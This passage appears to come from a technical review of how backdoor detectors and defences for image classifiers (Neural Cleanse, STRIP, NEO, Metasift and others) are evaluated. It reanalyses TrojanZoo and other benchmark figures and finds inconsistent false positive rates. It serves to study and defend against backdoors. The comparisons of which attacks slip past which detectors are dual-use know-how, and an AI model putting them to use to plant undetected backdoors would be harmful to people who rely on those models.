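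Pang and colleagues also used the index of the true target class. A defender doesn't know this index and sees only which classes exceed the threshold. For a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, *Neural Cleanse* flagged the target class and 23 others. A test that scores only whether a model was flagged would count this as a success, but the defender still wouldn't know which of the 24 classes the attacker had chosen. A report should therefore distinguish models that a detector only flagged from models for which it also identified the target class.

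### Does the recovered trigger match the real one?

Pang and colleagues compare recovered triggers with real ones by size and overlap. Size is the sum of the mask's values, so nine fully replaced pixels have a size of 9, as do eighteen pixels with mask values of 0.5. Overlap is the Jaccard similarity of the two masks, which is the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in either. If a recovered 3×3 square lies one pixel to the side of the real one, the squares share six pixels and together cover twelve, so the overlap is 0.5.

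The real triggers in this test were opaque 3×3 squares with a size of 9. Each cell gives the recovered trigger's size, then its overlap with the real one:

| Attack | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | DeepInspect | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 4.98; 0.55 | 5.63; 0.70 | 9.65; 0.25 | 17.74; 0.42 |
| TrojanNN | 4.65; 0.70 | 4.47; 0.42 | 6.88; 0.17 | 17.91; 0.55 |
| Reflection Backdoor | 2.64; 0.89 | 3.03; 0.70 | 4.77; 0.30 | 17.60; 0.70 |
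| Latent Backdoor | 7.52; 0.21 | 7.65; 0.21 | 20.17; 0.21 | 17.29; 0.42 |
| Adversarial Backdoor Embedding | 5.84; 0.42 | 5.65; 0.42 | 10.21; 0.30 | 17.46; 0.31 |
| IMC | 8.63; 0.13 | 8.69; 0.13 | 12.78; 0.25 | 17.67; 0.31 |

A recovered trigger can score well on size but poorly on overlap, or the reverse. For IMC, Neural Cleanse recovered a trigger that was almost exactly the right size but mostly in the wrong place. The trigger it recovered for Reflection Backdoor was less than a third of the right size but had the highest overlap, presumably because the mask covered the right pixels with low values.

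ABS had the highest anomaly indices but recovered triggers about twice the real size. Pang and colleagues suggest this is because ABS reconstructs the trigger from the single most abnormal neuron, while the backdoor may depend on several. This fits the finding that ABS's recovered triggers overlapped the real ones better for Latent Backdoor and IMC, which they believe concentrate the backdoor in fewer neurons.

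The settings may also explain the sizes. In these experiments, the penalty on mask size had a weight of 0.1 below a size of 16, compared with 10 between 16 and 100. The penalty therefore pushed large masks strongly towards 16 but did little to shrink them further. All the triggers ABS recovered were between 16 and 18 in size, whatever the attack. This need not hurt detection, because a trigger twice as large as necessary can still reveal the right class.

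Some overlap figures are hard to reconcile with the mask sizes. Mask values can't exceed 1, so a mask of size 17.6 must cover at least 18 pixels, and its overlap with a nine-pixel trigger can't exceed 0.5. Yet ABS's average overlap for Reflection Backdoor is 0.70. The ten models' masks may have varied widely in size, or the program may have compared only the strongest pixels. The overlap figures are best treated as approximate. Pang and colleagues say they measured recovery only for models that an inspector had detected, but they include DeepInspect, whose average index never exceeded 0.76.

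Poor overlap doesn't always mean that recovery failed. *Neural Cleanse* found that a recovered trigger could work as well as the original without resembling it. In two face-recognition models with TrojanNN backdoors, the original triggers had sizes of 3,481 and 3,598. The recovered triggers had sizes of 311 and 574 and appeared elsewhere in the image, but still had success rates above 97.5%. TrojanNN ties its backdoor to particular neurons. Many different patterns can activate those neurons, and the search finds a small one.

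In simpler BadNets models, the recovered trigger matched the real one more closely. For a traffic-sign trigger of size 16, the recovered trigger had a size of 14.71 and was in the same corner. The two can still differ because the network may not learn the trigger's exact shape and colour, and the size penalty removes pixels that aren't needed to activate the backdoor. A user who wants to repair the model should therefore also measure the recovered trigger's attack success rate (ASR) and check whether it activates the same neurons as the real one.

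### STRIP and the entropy of blended images

STRIP checks images one at a time while the model is in use. A trigger that works on any image should keep working when the image is blended with another. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *STRIP* with a handwritten 8. The model's predictions varied when they blended a clean 8 with other digits, but it classified every blend as a 7 when the 8 carried a trigger with 7 as the target class.

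To test an image, STRIP follows these steps:

1. Blend the image with N clean images, one at a time.
2. Run each blend through the model and calculate the entropy of the predicted probabilities, H = −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ, where yᵢ is the probability of class i.
3. Average the N entropies and flag the image if the average is below a threshold.

Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about an image's class. If the model gives one class a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, the entropy is 0.08. It is 1 if the probability is split evenly between two classes, and 3.32 if it is split evenly among ten. An image with a strong trigger should have an average entropy near 0.

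The formula measures how uncertain the model is about each blend, whereas the example of the 8 illustrates how much the answers differ between blends. If a model classified four blends of a clean image with complete confidence as a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, the average entropy would be 0 and STRIP would flag the image. The method works to the extent that blending clean images makes the model unsure, so an overconfident model could cause extra false positives.

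The defender can set the threshold using only clean images. On CIFAR-10, Gao and colleagues found that the entropies of clean images had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. In a normal distribution, 1% of values lie more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, so a threshold of about 0.27 should give a 1% false positive rate. They used 0.28. The normal distribution is only an approximation, and on MNIST, for a false positive rate of 0.05%, it gave a negative threshold, which is useless because entropy can't be negative.

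STRIP can detect some backdoors that are hard for Neural Cleanse to find. When a trigger covers the whole image, the target class may not have an unusually small recovered trigger, but STRIP's blending can still reveal the backdoor. Gao and colleagues tested a trigger of this kind, a 70% transparent Hello Kitty picture, and STRIP separated all the triggered images from the clean ones. STRIP also worked when each of the ten classes had its own trigger. Neural Cleanse's outlier test relies on most classes being clean, so in this case it has no normal group for comparison.

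STRIP is weaker against a trigger that works only on images from certain classes, because blending in an image from another class may stop the trigger from working. Gao and colleagues trained a model to classify triggered images as horses only if they came from seven chosen classes. Triggered and clean images still had different entropy distributions, but the researchers concluded that a defender with no triggered examples would probably miss the attack.

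### TrojanZoo's input-filtering results

NEO, the other input filter that Pang and colleagues tested, looks for the part of an image that controls the prediction. According to TrojanZoo's documentation, it covers random regions with the image's dominant colour. If covering a region changes the prediction, NEO tests whether the covered pixels act as a trigger. It flags the image if their ASR is above 80%.

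For each of the ten models per attack, Pang and colleagues used 100 triggered images and 100 clean ones. They set the false positive rate at 0.05 and reported these true positive rates:

| Attack | STRIP | NEO |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| TrojanNN | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Reflection Backdoor | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Targeted Backdoor | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Latent Backdoor | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor | 0.10 | 0.64 |
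| Adversarial Backdoor Embedding | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| IMC | 0.99 | 0.29 |

STRIP flagged 7 in 100 BadNets images at a setting meant to flag 5 in 100 clean ones, which is hardly better than flagging at random. It flagged almost every IMC image. These figures need some caution because other statistics in the paper imply that the actual false positive rates were not 5 in 100.

Pang and colleagues attribute STRIP's uneven results to how strongly each trigger dominates when the input is blended with another image. TrojanZoo gives both images equal weight, so an opaque trigger appears at half strength. IMC and Latent Backdoor triggers still control the prediction at that strength. The adaptive version of IMC also trains on correctly labelled images with faint triggers, so the model learns to ignore a trigger that blending has weakened.

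NEO's rate is close to 0.29 for five of the eight attacks, perhaps because of how many regions it tries. A 3×3 region has 900 possible positions in a 32×32 image, and NEO samples 100 by default. If the trigger is in a corner and NEO has to cover at least six of its nine pixels, only three positions work, and 100 random tries would include at least one about 28% of the time. For Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor, which needs an exact pattern, covering a single pixel may be enough. Nine positions do that, which raises the chance to 63%, close to the reported 0.64. This calculation ignores NEO's check of the hidden pixels, so the match may be a coincidence, but a user could test this by sampling more regions.

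The NEO filter detected larger triggers more often, which would make sense if NEO is more likely to cover an important part of a larger trigger. The STRIP filter was less sensitive to trigger size but did somewhat worse with larger triggers.

### Running times

Pang and colleagues timed the detectors on one Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 graphics processor. NeuronInspect took 46 seconds per model and DeepInspect about 7 minutes. Neural Cleanse and ABS each took about half an hour, and TABOR took 70 minutes. Running all five on 80 backdoored models and 20 clean ones would take nine or ten days on one such processor.

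For the input filters, the time per image matters more. STRIP took 0.18 seconds and NEO took 7.7, so checking 10,000 images would take half an hour with STRIP and about 21 hours with NEO. A delay of 7.7 seconds would rule out NEO for a car that has to recognise a traffic sign, although Pang and colleagues describe most defences as adding little overhead.

STRIP's running time depends largely on the number of blends, which TrojanZoo sets to 64 by default. Gao and colleagues found that 10 were enough for traffic signs, and on their hardware this added 6.1 milliseconds to a prediction that normally took 4.6. They suggest increasing the number of blends until the spread of entropies on clean images stops changing much, which a defender can check without triggered images.

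Neural Cleanse is slow when a model has many classes. Checking the 1,283-class face model in *Neural Cleanse* took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total, and a full check of a more complicated model could take up to 17 days. A faster version stops the searches early, then completes them only for the 100 classes with the smallest triggers and 100 randomly chosen classes, which show how much trigger sizes normally vary. This reduced the total time to 1.3 hours and gave an anomaly index of 3.92, compared with 3.91 for the full search.

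### What a detector report needs

A report on a detector has to give the threshold, how the researchers chose it and, for an anomaly index, whether the formula includes the constant. *Complex Backdoor Detection* (Liu, 2022) compared detectors on 20 clean CIFAR-10 models and 20 backdoored models for each of two attacks, and counted correct and incorrect verdicts, which is more useful than giving an average index. But for DeepInspect, NeuronInspect and TABOR, it used whichever threshold best separated the clean and backdoored models. A defender can't choose a threshold this way without knowing which models have backdoors, so the results show the best these three detectors could have done. A fairer test would set the threshold on one group of models and measure both error rates on another.

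The false positive rate should be measured on clean models with the same architecture and dataset as the backdoored ones, and reported with the number of clean models tested. Even zero false alarms on 20 clean models leaves considerable uncertainty, because a detector that wrongly flags 14% of clean models has about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 20.

The spread of the scores matters as much as their average. The most useful format is a table with one row per model, showing the model's highest index, the class with that index, the true target class if there is one, and the ASR. Readers can then apply another threshold or calculate the detection rate. For an input filter, the report should give rates for each model separately, since a rate pooled over 1,000 images from ten models can hide one model on which the filter fails completely.

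Readers need to know the graphics processor, network, image size and number of classes to interpret a detector's running time. They also need to know whether the time includes preparation, such as measuring the entropies of clean inputs to set STRIP's threshold, or only the check itself.

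## Checking a re-implemented detector against its original

A framework's result for a detector can be far from the original one, as happened with STRIP. Gao and colleagues, who introduced STRIP, reported that it caught every triggered CIFAR-10 image in their main tests. TrojanZoo's version caught 7% of BadNets images. Readers need to know which parts of the program and the test differ before they can conclude that STRIP is a poor detector.

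### What can change in a rewrite

Several libraries contain a detector called STRIP, but the programs use different settings and return different things:

| Version | Blends per image | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 100 in the main tests | From a normal curve fitted to clean images' entropies | Verdict on each image |
| TrojanZoo | 64 | From a false positive rate of 5% | Verdict on each image |
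| BackdoorBench | No default given | Smallest and largest entropy of clean images | True and false positive rates |
| ART | 20 | From a rate of 1% | A classifier with the defence added |

The rule described in BackdoorBench's *detection_infer.strip* makes the false positive rate depend on how many clean images the user supplies. With 100 images, a new clean image has about a 1% chance of having lower entropy than all of them, and the same chance of having higher entropy. If the program flags both cases, it will wrongly flag about 2% of clean images. With 1,000 images, the rate falls to about 0.2%, but the detector also misses more triggers.

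The choice of threshold affects detection in one of the original tests, which used a trigger with 80% transparency. The lowest entropy for a clean image was 0.0040, and the highest for a triggered image was 0.0172. Gao and colleagues' rule set the threshold at 0.1526 and caught every triggered image. A threshold at the lowest clean entropy would have missed at least one.

A parameter's name can also be misleading. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's version of STRIP has a 1% setting called "false acceptance rate". In the original paper, that term means the share of triggered images that STRIP misses. A defender who has no triggered images can't set that rate in advance, so the parameter probably controls the share of clean images that STRIP flags.

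A re-implementation may change a detector's task. BackdoorMBTI, a framework for images, text and audio, has a version of STRIP that returns a cleaned dataset, according to its *Defenses* page. A score for that cleaning doesn't show how well STRIP would filter images while a model is in use.

Differences in preprocessing are harder to spot. Programs usually subtract a mean μ from the pixel values and divide by a standard deviation σ before passing them to the network. Blending two images a and b with weights of 0.5 gives the same result before or after this step, but adding them does not. Adding first gives (a + b − μ)/σ, while adding afterwards gives (a + b − 2μ)/σ, which makes the whole image darker.

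For detectors that search for a trigger, the result also depends on the number of optimiser steps. Pang and colleagues gave Neural Cleanse ten passes through the data for each class. In the earlier ten-class example, if the search had stopped when the target class's trigger had shrunk to 36 instead of 9, the anomaly index would have been 1.75 instead of 9.0, and the model would have passed as clean.

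A framework can run a detector against any attack in its library, including attacks the detector was not designed for. STRIP, for example, blends each input with other inputs, so it can detect a trigger only if the trigger still works after blending.

### STRIP's two results side by side

Gao and colleagues report the share of triggered images missed, so a miss rate of 0% is a true positive rate of 100%. Their closest test to TrojanZoo's used CIFAR-10 and a small opaque trigger:

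| | Original test | TrojanZoo's BadNets test |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Small pattern from earlier research | 3×3 square |
| Attack success rate | 100% | 93.3% |
| Network | 8 convolutional layers | ResNet18 |
| Clean accuracy | 87.2% | 95.3% |
| Blends per image | 100 | 64 |
| Blending weights | Not given | 0.5 for each image |
| Intended false positive rate | 1% | 5% |
| Test images | 2,000 clean, 2,000 triggered | 100 of each for each of ten models |
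| True positive rate | 100% | 7% |

The original STRIP paper also has some inconsistencies. Gao and colleagues write that an intended false positive rate of 1% always kept the miss rate below 1%, but it was 1.85% for a square trigger on MNIST. They also report an average miss rate of 0.46%, but the five results at this setting average 0.37%. The average of 1.85% and three zeros would be 0.46%. These slips don't affect the comparison, since STRIP caught over 98% of triggered images in its worst case.

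Their thresholds are more reproducible. Recalculating them from the published means and standard deviations of the clean entropies gives values within about 0.01 of those reported.

### Which differences could explain the gap

Several of the differences in the table are unlikely causes. TrojanZoo's higher false positive rate should make STRIP catch more triggers, not fewer. In the original CIFAR-10 test, a target false positive rate of 5% would have raised the threshold from 0.28 to about 0.48, and no triggered image had an entropy above 0.00000001. The number of blends is also unlikely to be the cause, because 10 were enough in the original traffic-sign test.

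BadNets' lower success rate can explain only a small part of the gap. If STRIP had missed every image on which the attack failed and caught the rest, its true positive rate would still have been 93%. Excluding images on which the attack failed is still reasonable, because most of the triggered images that STRIP missed in the original study no longer fooled the model.

STRIP caught 98% of the MNIST images carrying a nine-pixel square, which has as many pixels as TrojanZoo's trigger, so a small trigger is not enough to defeat it. But MNIST digits have plain black backgrounds, so a square in the corner may be easier to recognise after blending than it would be in photographs.

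Gao and colleagues didn't test STRIP on ResNet18, but their results on other networks also give no reason to think that a deeper, more accurate network would reduce detection to 7%. STRIP caught every triggered traffic sign on a ResNet20, which has a similar design to ResNet18. On CIFAR-10, at an intended false positive rate of 1%, it missed 0.6% of triggered images on a network with two convolutional layers and did slightly better on the eight-layer network.

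TrojanZoo's STRIP program caught 99% of IMC images and 91% of Latent Backdoor images, so it can't be entirely broken, and whatever went wrong depends on the attack.

That leaves the blending weights and the strength of the backdoor as the best candidates. The original program blends images with `cv2.addWeighted`, which accepts any pair of weights, and the paper doesn't give the weights. If both weights are 0.5, blending a white trigger pixel (255) with a grey pixel (100) gives 178, much weaker than the trigger the network learned. If both weights are 1 and the sum is capped at 255, the trigger pixel stays white. The original published code should show which weights it used.

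One of the original STRIP results makes a strong blend more plausible. STRIP detected 99.9% of images carrying a 90% transparent trigger, at an intended false positive rate of 0.5%. Equal weights would have made that trigger 95% transparent in every blend, so either blending weakened the trigger less than that or the network could respond to an extremely faint one.

The original attack seems to have produced a stronger backdoor. Its success rate with an 80% transparent trigger was 100%, compared with 72.4% for TrojanZoo's BadNets. The triggers had different patterns, so this doesn't show that the training was better. But a backdoor that works with faint triggers should also survive blending.

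The gap is therefore well documented, but the explanation from blending and backdoor strength is a conjecture. A direct test would run TrojanZoo's STRIP on the same BadNets models with several values of `strip_alpha`, the blending weight. TrojanZoo's documentation lists a default of 0.5 but doesn't specify which of the two images the weight applies to, so the test would need values both above and below 0.5. If detection rises sharply when the tested image has more weight, blending explains much of the gap.

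### Recalculating the false positive rates

In the TrojanZoo paper, Pang and colleagues say they fixed the false positive rate at 0.05 for both STRIP and NEO, but figures in their appendix imply other rates.

The appendix gives each detector's precision, which is the share of flagged images that really have a trigger. The test used equal numbers of clean and triggered images, so if there are n of each, the detector flags TPR × n triggered images and FPR × n clean ones. This gives:

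precision = TPR / (TPR + FPR)

Rearranging it gives the false positive rate:

FPR = TPR × (1 − precision) / precision

For STRIP on BadNets, the true positive rate is 0.07 and the precision is 0.41. The false positive rate is therefore 0.07 × 0.59 / 0.41, or about 0.10. The same calculation for every attack gives:

| Attack | STRIP: TPR | STRIP: implied FPR | NEO: TPR | NEO: implied FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
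| BadNets | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| TrojanNN | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Reflection Backdoor | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Targeted Backdoor | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Latent Backdoor | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Adversarial Backdoor Embedding | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| IMC | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

These values are approximate because the published figures are rounded averages over ten models, and an average precision needn't equal the precision calculated from average rates. Calculating the false positive rate from accuracy avoids the averaging problem. With equal numbers of clean and triggered images, FPR = 1 + TPR − 2 × accuracy. STRIP's accuracy of 0.48 on BadNets gives a false positive rate of 0.11, and NEO's accuracy of 0.36 on Targeted Backdoor gives 0.64. Both calculations contradict the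 stated 0.05.

Chance is not a good explanation either. Each attack has 1,000 clean images, 100 for each of ten models. A true false-alarm rate of 0.05 would usually produce about 36 to 64 false alarms, but STRIP's figures imply about 100 and most of NEO's imply at most one or two. A misprint could explain a single odd number, but NEO's precision and accuracy on Targeted Backdoor both differ in the same direction from what a rate of 0.05 would produce.

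The appendix's recall (true positive rate) figures match the main results for all 16 combinations of detector and attack. This suggests that both sets come from the same experiment and that the 0.05 does not accurately describe what happened.

STRIP's rate of 0.10 may have arisen because TrojanZoo's program flagged both the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of clean entropies. The original method flags only low values, but BackdoorBench's documentation describes thresholds at both ends. TrojanZoo's code history could show whether its program once used both.

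The 0.05 false positive rate may not have applied to NEO. NEO's documented settings include a fixed threshold of 80% for the hidden pixels' success rate but no false positive rate, and Pang and colleagues list the same threshold for their experiments. They do not explain why NEO flagged about two-thirds of clean images on models with Targeted Backdoor.

The recalculated rates change the comparison between the two detectors. On BadNets, NEO's lead is larger than it looked, since it caught four times as many triggered images as STRIP with almost no false alarms. On Targeted Backdoor, STRIP was clearly better. NEO scored higher on that attack, 0.36 to 0.27, but it flagged clean images more often than triggered ones.

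The recalculation also makes STRIP's result on BadNets stranger. STRIP flagged 7% of triggered images and about 10% of clean ones, which is slightly worse than flagging at random. A half-strength trigger could produce this if it led the network to split its probability between the target class and the classes in the blended images, which would raise entropy. This is consistent with the conjecture about blending but doesn't confirm it.

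STRIP and NEO are now difficult to rank on Latent Backdoor and IMC. If 100 of 10,000 images carried an IMC trigger, STRIP would catch 99 and raise about 990 false alarms, while NEO would catch 29 and raise few or none. A fair comparison would adjust both detectors to the same measured false positive rate.

The December 2020 and February 2022 versions contain the same appendix figures. The conference version (Pang et al., Euro S&P 2022, pp. 684–702) is also worth checking before citing the discrepancy.

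### Other mismatches in TrojanZoo's tables

Reflection Backdoor's success rate on CIFAR-10 is 52.1% in the comparison of datasets but 79.2% in the experiments on fine-tuning, trigger shape, retraining and batch mixing. BadNets, TrojanNN, Latent Backdoor and IMC each have the same score in all five experiments, so a change of settings affecting every attack can't explain the difference.

The choice between the two figures affects the paper's conclusions. At 52.1%, Reflection Backdoor is weaker than BadNets, and its success rate falls by 9.3 points on CIFAR-100. At 79.2%, it is stronger than BadNets, and the drop is 36.4 points. The attack picks its reflection from a pool of images, so a second set of models could have produced a different average, but the paper doesn't mention a second set.

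The caption for the comparison of mixing methods describes the triggers as opaque, which is almost certainly wrong, at least for batch mixing. With batch mixing, BadNets and TrojanNN each get the same score as they do with an 80% transparent trigger. TrojanNN's score is 91.5%, but it scores 99.9% or 100% with opaque triggers elsewhere in the paper. Latent Backdoor and IMC score 100% at either transparency, so their scores can't show which trigger was used.

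The December 2020 version of the TrojanZoo paper by Pang and colleagues appears to contain a copying error. It reports the same success rate, 68.41%, for Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor and Adversarial Backdoor Embedding on the GTSRB traffic signs with an 80% transparent trigger. Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor failed at that transparency on both CIFAR datasets, so the figure probably belongs only to Adversarial Backdoor Embedding.

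None of these errors overturns the paper's broad finding that detectors do much better against some attacks than others, but they make it risky to quote a single table cell or to treat a small difference between two attacks as real.

### The case for shared code

Readers can find these mistakes because Pang and colleagues published more than they had to. Without the appendix, the false positive rate of 0.05 would have looked like an ordinary experimental detail. They also listed their settings and released their code, so others can test the explanations above. TrojanZoo's README includes example scripts for reproducing the paper's results.

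The discrepancies don't show that TrojanZoo is less reliable than private code. A team that writes its own version of STRIP for one paper can make the same mistakes, and if it publishes only a true positive rate, readers won't be able to tell. A correction to shared code can also reach every later user.

But shared code also spreads errors. If ten research teams use TrojanZoo's STRIP as a baseline and its blending weakens the triggers too much, all ten will report that their new detector beats STRIP. Their agreement would look like independent evidence, even though it comes from the same code. The conflicting rates remained in the paper after more than a year and a substantial revision, so publication doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked the figures.

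If a framework also releases its trained models, users can check a detector without wondering whether a new training run produced a weaker backdoor. BackdoorBench's maintainers promise to do this for their leaderboard.

### Reproduce one result, then change one setting

The safest way to check a rewritten detector is to begin with a result its inventors published. For STRIP, the CIFAR-10 test with the small trigger is a good choice because Gao and colleagues give enough detail to check each stage:

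1. Train the eight-layer network with a batch size of 64 for 125 epochs. The learning rate starts at 0.001, then falls to 0.0005 after 75 epochs and 0.0003 after 100. The backdoored model should have a clean accuracy of about 87% and an attack success rate near 100%.
2. Run the inventors' own program on this model with 100 blends per image. The clean entropies should have a mean of about 0.97 and a standard deviation of about 0.30.
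3. Run the framework's version on the same model, using the same test images, blending images and weights. Compare the entropy of each image, since two programs can both detect 100% of triggers and still calculate different scores.
4. Change one detector setting at a time, such as the number of blends, the weights or the threshold rule, and measure both error rates after each change.
5. Change the network, and only then the trigger and the attack.

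Comparing individual entropies helps identify small coding differences. If the framework uses natural logarithms where the original uses base 2, every entropy will be 0.69 times as large, and the mean will be about 0.67. If it sums the blends' entropies instead of averaging them, every score will be 100 times too large. Either difference would make a threshold copied from the paper unusable, but wouldn't matter if the program recalculates its threshold.

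Detector settings should be checked before the network and the attack because changing them doesn't require new training. At TrojanZoo's measured speed of 0.18 seconds per image, checking 2,000 images with a new blending weight takes about six minutes. If the user trains new models, each setting needs several, because repeated runs can differ by chance.

Changing one setting at a time can miss causes that work together. STRIP might detect a strong backdoor with equal blending weights, and a weak backdoor with a stronger blend, but fail on a weak backdoor with equal weights. If no single change reproduces the drop, the next step is to test the most likely pair of changes together. For STRIP, that means four tests, with each blending method run on both the original backdoored model and TrojanZoo's BadNets model.

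The user should measure the false positive rate on clean images that were not used to set the threshold, and report the number of images flagged as well as the intended rate. With the counts for clean and triggered images, a reader can calculate precision and accuracy and check whether two detectors ran at the same false positive rate.

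## Whether a ranking holds on other data, models and random seeds

A defence can rank first on one dataset and near last on another, even when its code is correct. Metasift is a defence designed to pick a clean subset out of poisoned training data. In experiments that Abad and colleagues published in November 2025, it was the only defence that worked on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes, but on the much smaller CIFAR-100 it left models with a clean accuracy of about 12%. A ranking may also depend on the network, the attack and the random choices made in training.

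### What defence papers usually test

The 183 papers in the survey by Abad and colleagues date from 2018 to 2025, and all but two come from nine leading conferences on AI and computer security. A typical paper tests its defence on three datasets, one to three types of network and up to five attacks. The most common dataset is CIFAR-10, the most common networks are ResNets, and the most common attacks are BadNets and Blended, which lays a faint second picture over the whole image. Only about a fifth of the papers use ImageNet-1K. The five defences that papers most often compare against all date from 2021 or earlier.

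The survey describes one of its main figures, 73%, inconsistently. In the introduction it is the share of defences evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but in the conclusion it is the share evaluated only on those two datasets. A paper that used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K would count only under the first description. The first is more plausible, because most papers used three datasets.

The survey is also inconsistent about how often papers test against adaptive attackers. Its introduction describes such tests as almost unknown, but it counts them in about 58% of papers (55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences).

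Many papers also leave out basic measurements. About 5% report how long the defence takes to run. Fewer than half report clean accuracy, while about 65% of AI papers and 80% of security papers report ASR. A low ASR is hard to interpret without clean accuracy, because a defence can stop an attack by ruining the model.

### Three datasets with default settings

Abad and colleagues ran published defences on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, using the networks ResNet-18, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and the transformer ViT-B/16. They tested the defences against BadNets, Blended, WaNet, AdvDoor and the clean-label attack Narcissus, mostly at poisoning rates of 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%. They also ran the defences on models with no backdoor.

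The paper gives the number of defences as 16 in the abstract and 15 elsewhere. Two defences share a row in its list, so there are 16 names in 15 rows, which may explain the difference. The main results come from 2,798 successful runs, which exclude timeouts and two of the detectors.

The following averages for six of the defences are at a poisoning rate of 5%:

| Defence | Approach | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy; ASR | ImageNet-1K: clean accuracy; ASR |
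|---|---|---|---|
| Metasift | Selects clean training data | 12.2%; 47.5% | 71.1%; 0.5% |
| NAD | Retrains the model to imitate a fine-tuned copy | 61.8%; 20.5% | 0.1%; 50.0% |
| PDB | Plants a harmless backdoor to override the attacker's | 62.2%; 22.0% | No result |
| Trap and Replace | Confines the backdoor to a replaceable part of the network | 53.3%; 17.9% | 14.4%; 11.0% |
| I-BAU | Makes the model unlearn likely triggers | 38.6%; 25.9% | 1.7%; 4.4% |
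| BadExpert | Detects triggered inputs | 82.2%; 87.9% | 76.9%; 69.0% |

NAD and PDB gave the best combination of accuracy and protection on MNIST and CIFAR-100. On MNIST, PDB kept clean accuracy near 99% and the attack success rate below 10%. But on ImageNet-1K, NAD left the models unusable and PDB did not finish within ten hours.

NAD's ASR of 50% on ImageNet-1K probably has little to do with the backdoor. Its clean accuracy is 0.1%, which a model would get by assigning every image to the same class out of 1,000. If that class is the target, the ASR is 100%, and otherwise it is 0%. An average of 50% would then mean that half the models assigned every image to the target class.

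Metasift succeeded on ImageNet-1K with all four networks, whose clean accuracy ranged from about 66% to 80%. These tests covered only BadNets, Blended and WaNet, because AdvDoor and Narcissus hardly worked on ImageNet-1K even without a defence. Metasift needs the training data, so it can't help someone who has only downloaded a finished model.

Metasift's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only 12.6% even when the training data contained no triggers, so poisoning doesn't explain its poor result. Other defences also considerably reduced the accuracy of clean models. On CIFAR-100, clean models averaged about 80% without a defence and 39.6% after I-BAU. A user who isn't sure that a model has a backdoor would want to know about this loss of accuracy before applying a repair.

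### Default settings and tuning

Abad and colleagues ran each defence with the default settings in its inventors' code. This is fair in that no defence benefits from extra tuning. A researcher who tries 50 settings for a new defence and one for each competitor gives the new defence an advantage, even if all the methods are equally good.

Running every defence with its original settings can affect defences unequally, because settings chosen on CIFAR-10 may not suit larger images or more classes. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that their approach probably underrates several defences. They also found that designers mostly chose settings by experiment and gave no clear way to choose them for new data. The results show how well a defence works when a user runs its code unchanged, which may be well below its best performance.

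In experiments with BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues varied one important setting of each defence on CIFAR-10. Changing it strongly affected three methods that prune neurons (ANP, CLP and EP) but had little effect on I-BAU or ABL, which make the model unlearn suspected triggers. I-BAU's collapse on ImageNet-1K may therefore have a cause other than a badly chosen setting, though a setting that hardly matters on CIFAR-10 could still matter on a larger dataset.

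A fair test of tuned defences would try the same number of settings for each one, such as 20. As with a detector's threshold, testers should choose among the settings on separate data, using only information a defender would have. That rules out picking the setting with the lowest ASR, because measuring ASR requires the attacker's trigger.

To measure how much each defence depended on the dataset, Abad and colleagues took the distance between its ASR on each dataset and its mean ASR, then averaged those distances. A defence with ASRs of 10%, 25% and 90% would have a mean of 41.7% and distances of 31.7, 16.7 and 48.3 points, giving a score of 32.2. Lower scores mean more consistent results, but not necessarily better ones. I-BAU had one of the lowest scores, partly because it ruined the ImageNet-1K models, which then rarely predicted the target class.

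### Other networks and other triggers

Changing the network can also reverse a result. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace reduced the average attack success rate to about 7% on DenseNet-121 but only to about 51% on ViT-B/16. On MNIST, many defences that preserved the accuracy of the three convolutional networks greatly reduced the transformer's accuracy.

Even closely related networks can produce different rankings. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, tested six repair methods on CIFAR-100 models with a BadNets backdoor. Among versions of each repair that reduced the ASR to 10% or less, they chose the one with the highest clean accuracy. The table shows how that accuracy changed, in percentage points:

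| Repair method | ResNet18 | PreActResNet18 | VGG19-BN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | −0.55 | −0.08 | +0.35 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | −0.58 | −0.25 | −1.27 |
| ANP | −1.91 | −0.45 | −0.48 |
| I-BAU | −4.60 | −3.91 | −2.62 |
| D3 | −7.72 | −6.64 | +0.92 |
| NAD | −8.98 | −0.49 | −2.42 |

D3, which moves a model's weights away from their backdoored starting point, ranked fifth on ResNet18, last on PreActResNet18 and first on VGG19-BN. NAD lost almost nine points on ResNet18 but only half a point on PreActResNet18, a variant with the same number of layers. Fine-Pruning ranked first or second on all three networks. However, Song and colleagues used only one backdoored model for each network, so some of the differences may come from the individual trained models rather than the network architectures.

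Comparisons of attacks also depend on the network. Tajalli and colleagues ranked eight attacks by how clearly triggered images stood apart in a network's internal features. The rankings on ResNet18 and VGG16 had a Kendall correlation of 0.73, so about 24 of the 28 pairs of attacks were in the same order. Between ResNet18 and the transformer ViT-Small, the correlation was 0.35, or about 19 of 28 pairs, partly because WaNet and BppAttack barely worked on the transformer.

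The choice of trigger mattered little for the best defences on MNIST. On CIFAR-100, Abad and colleagues found that NAD and PDB could reduce the ASR of some simple triggers to 1% or less while keeping clean accuracy between 60% and 70%. The Narcissus attack was harder to stop. Metasift and AIBD suppressed it only by reducing clean accuracy below 10%, while Trap and Replace left it with an ASR of about 22% and kept clean accuracy at about 53%.

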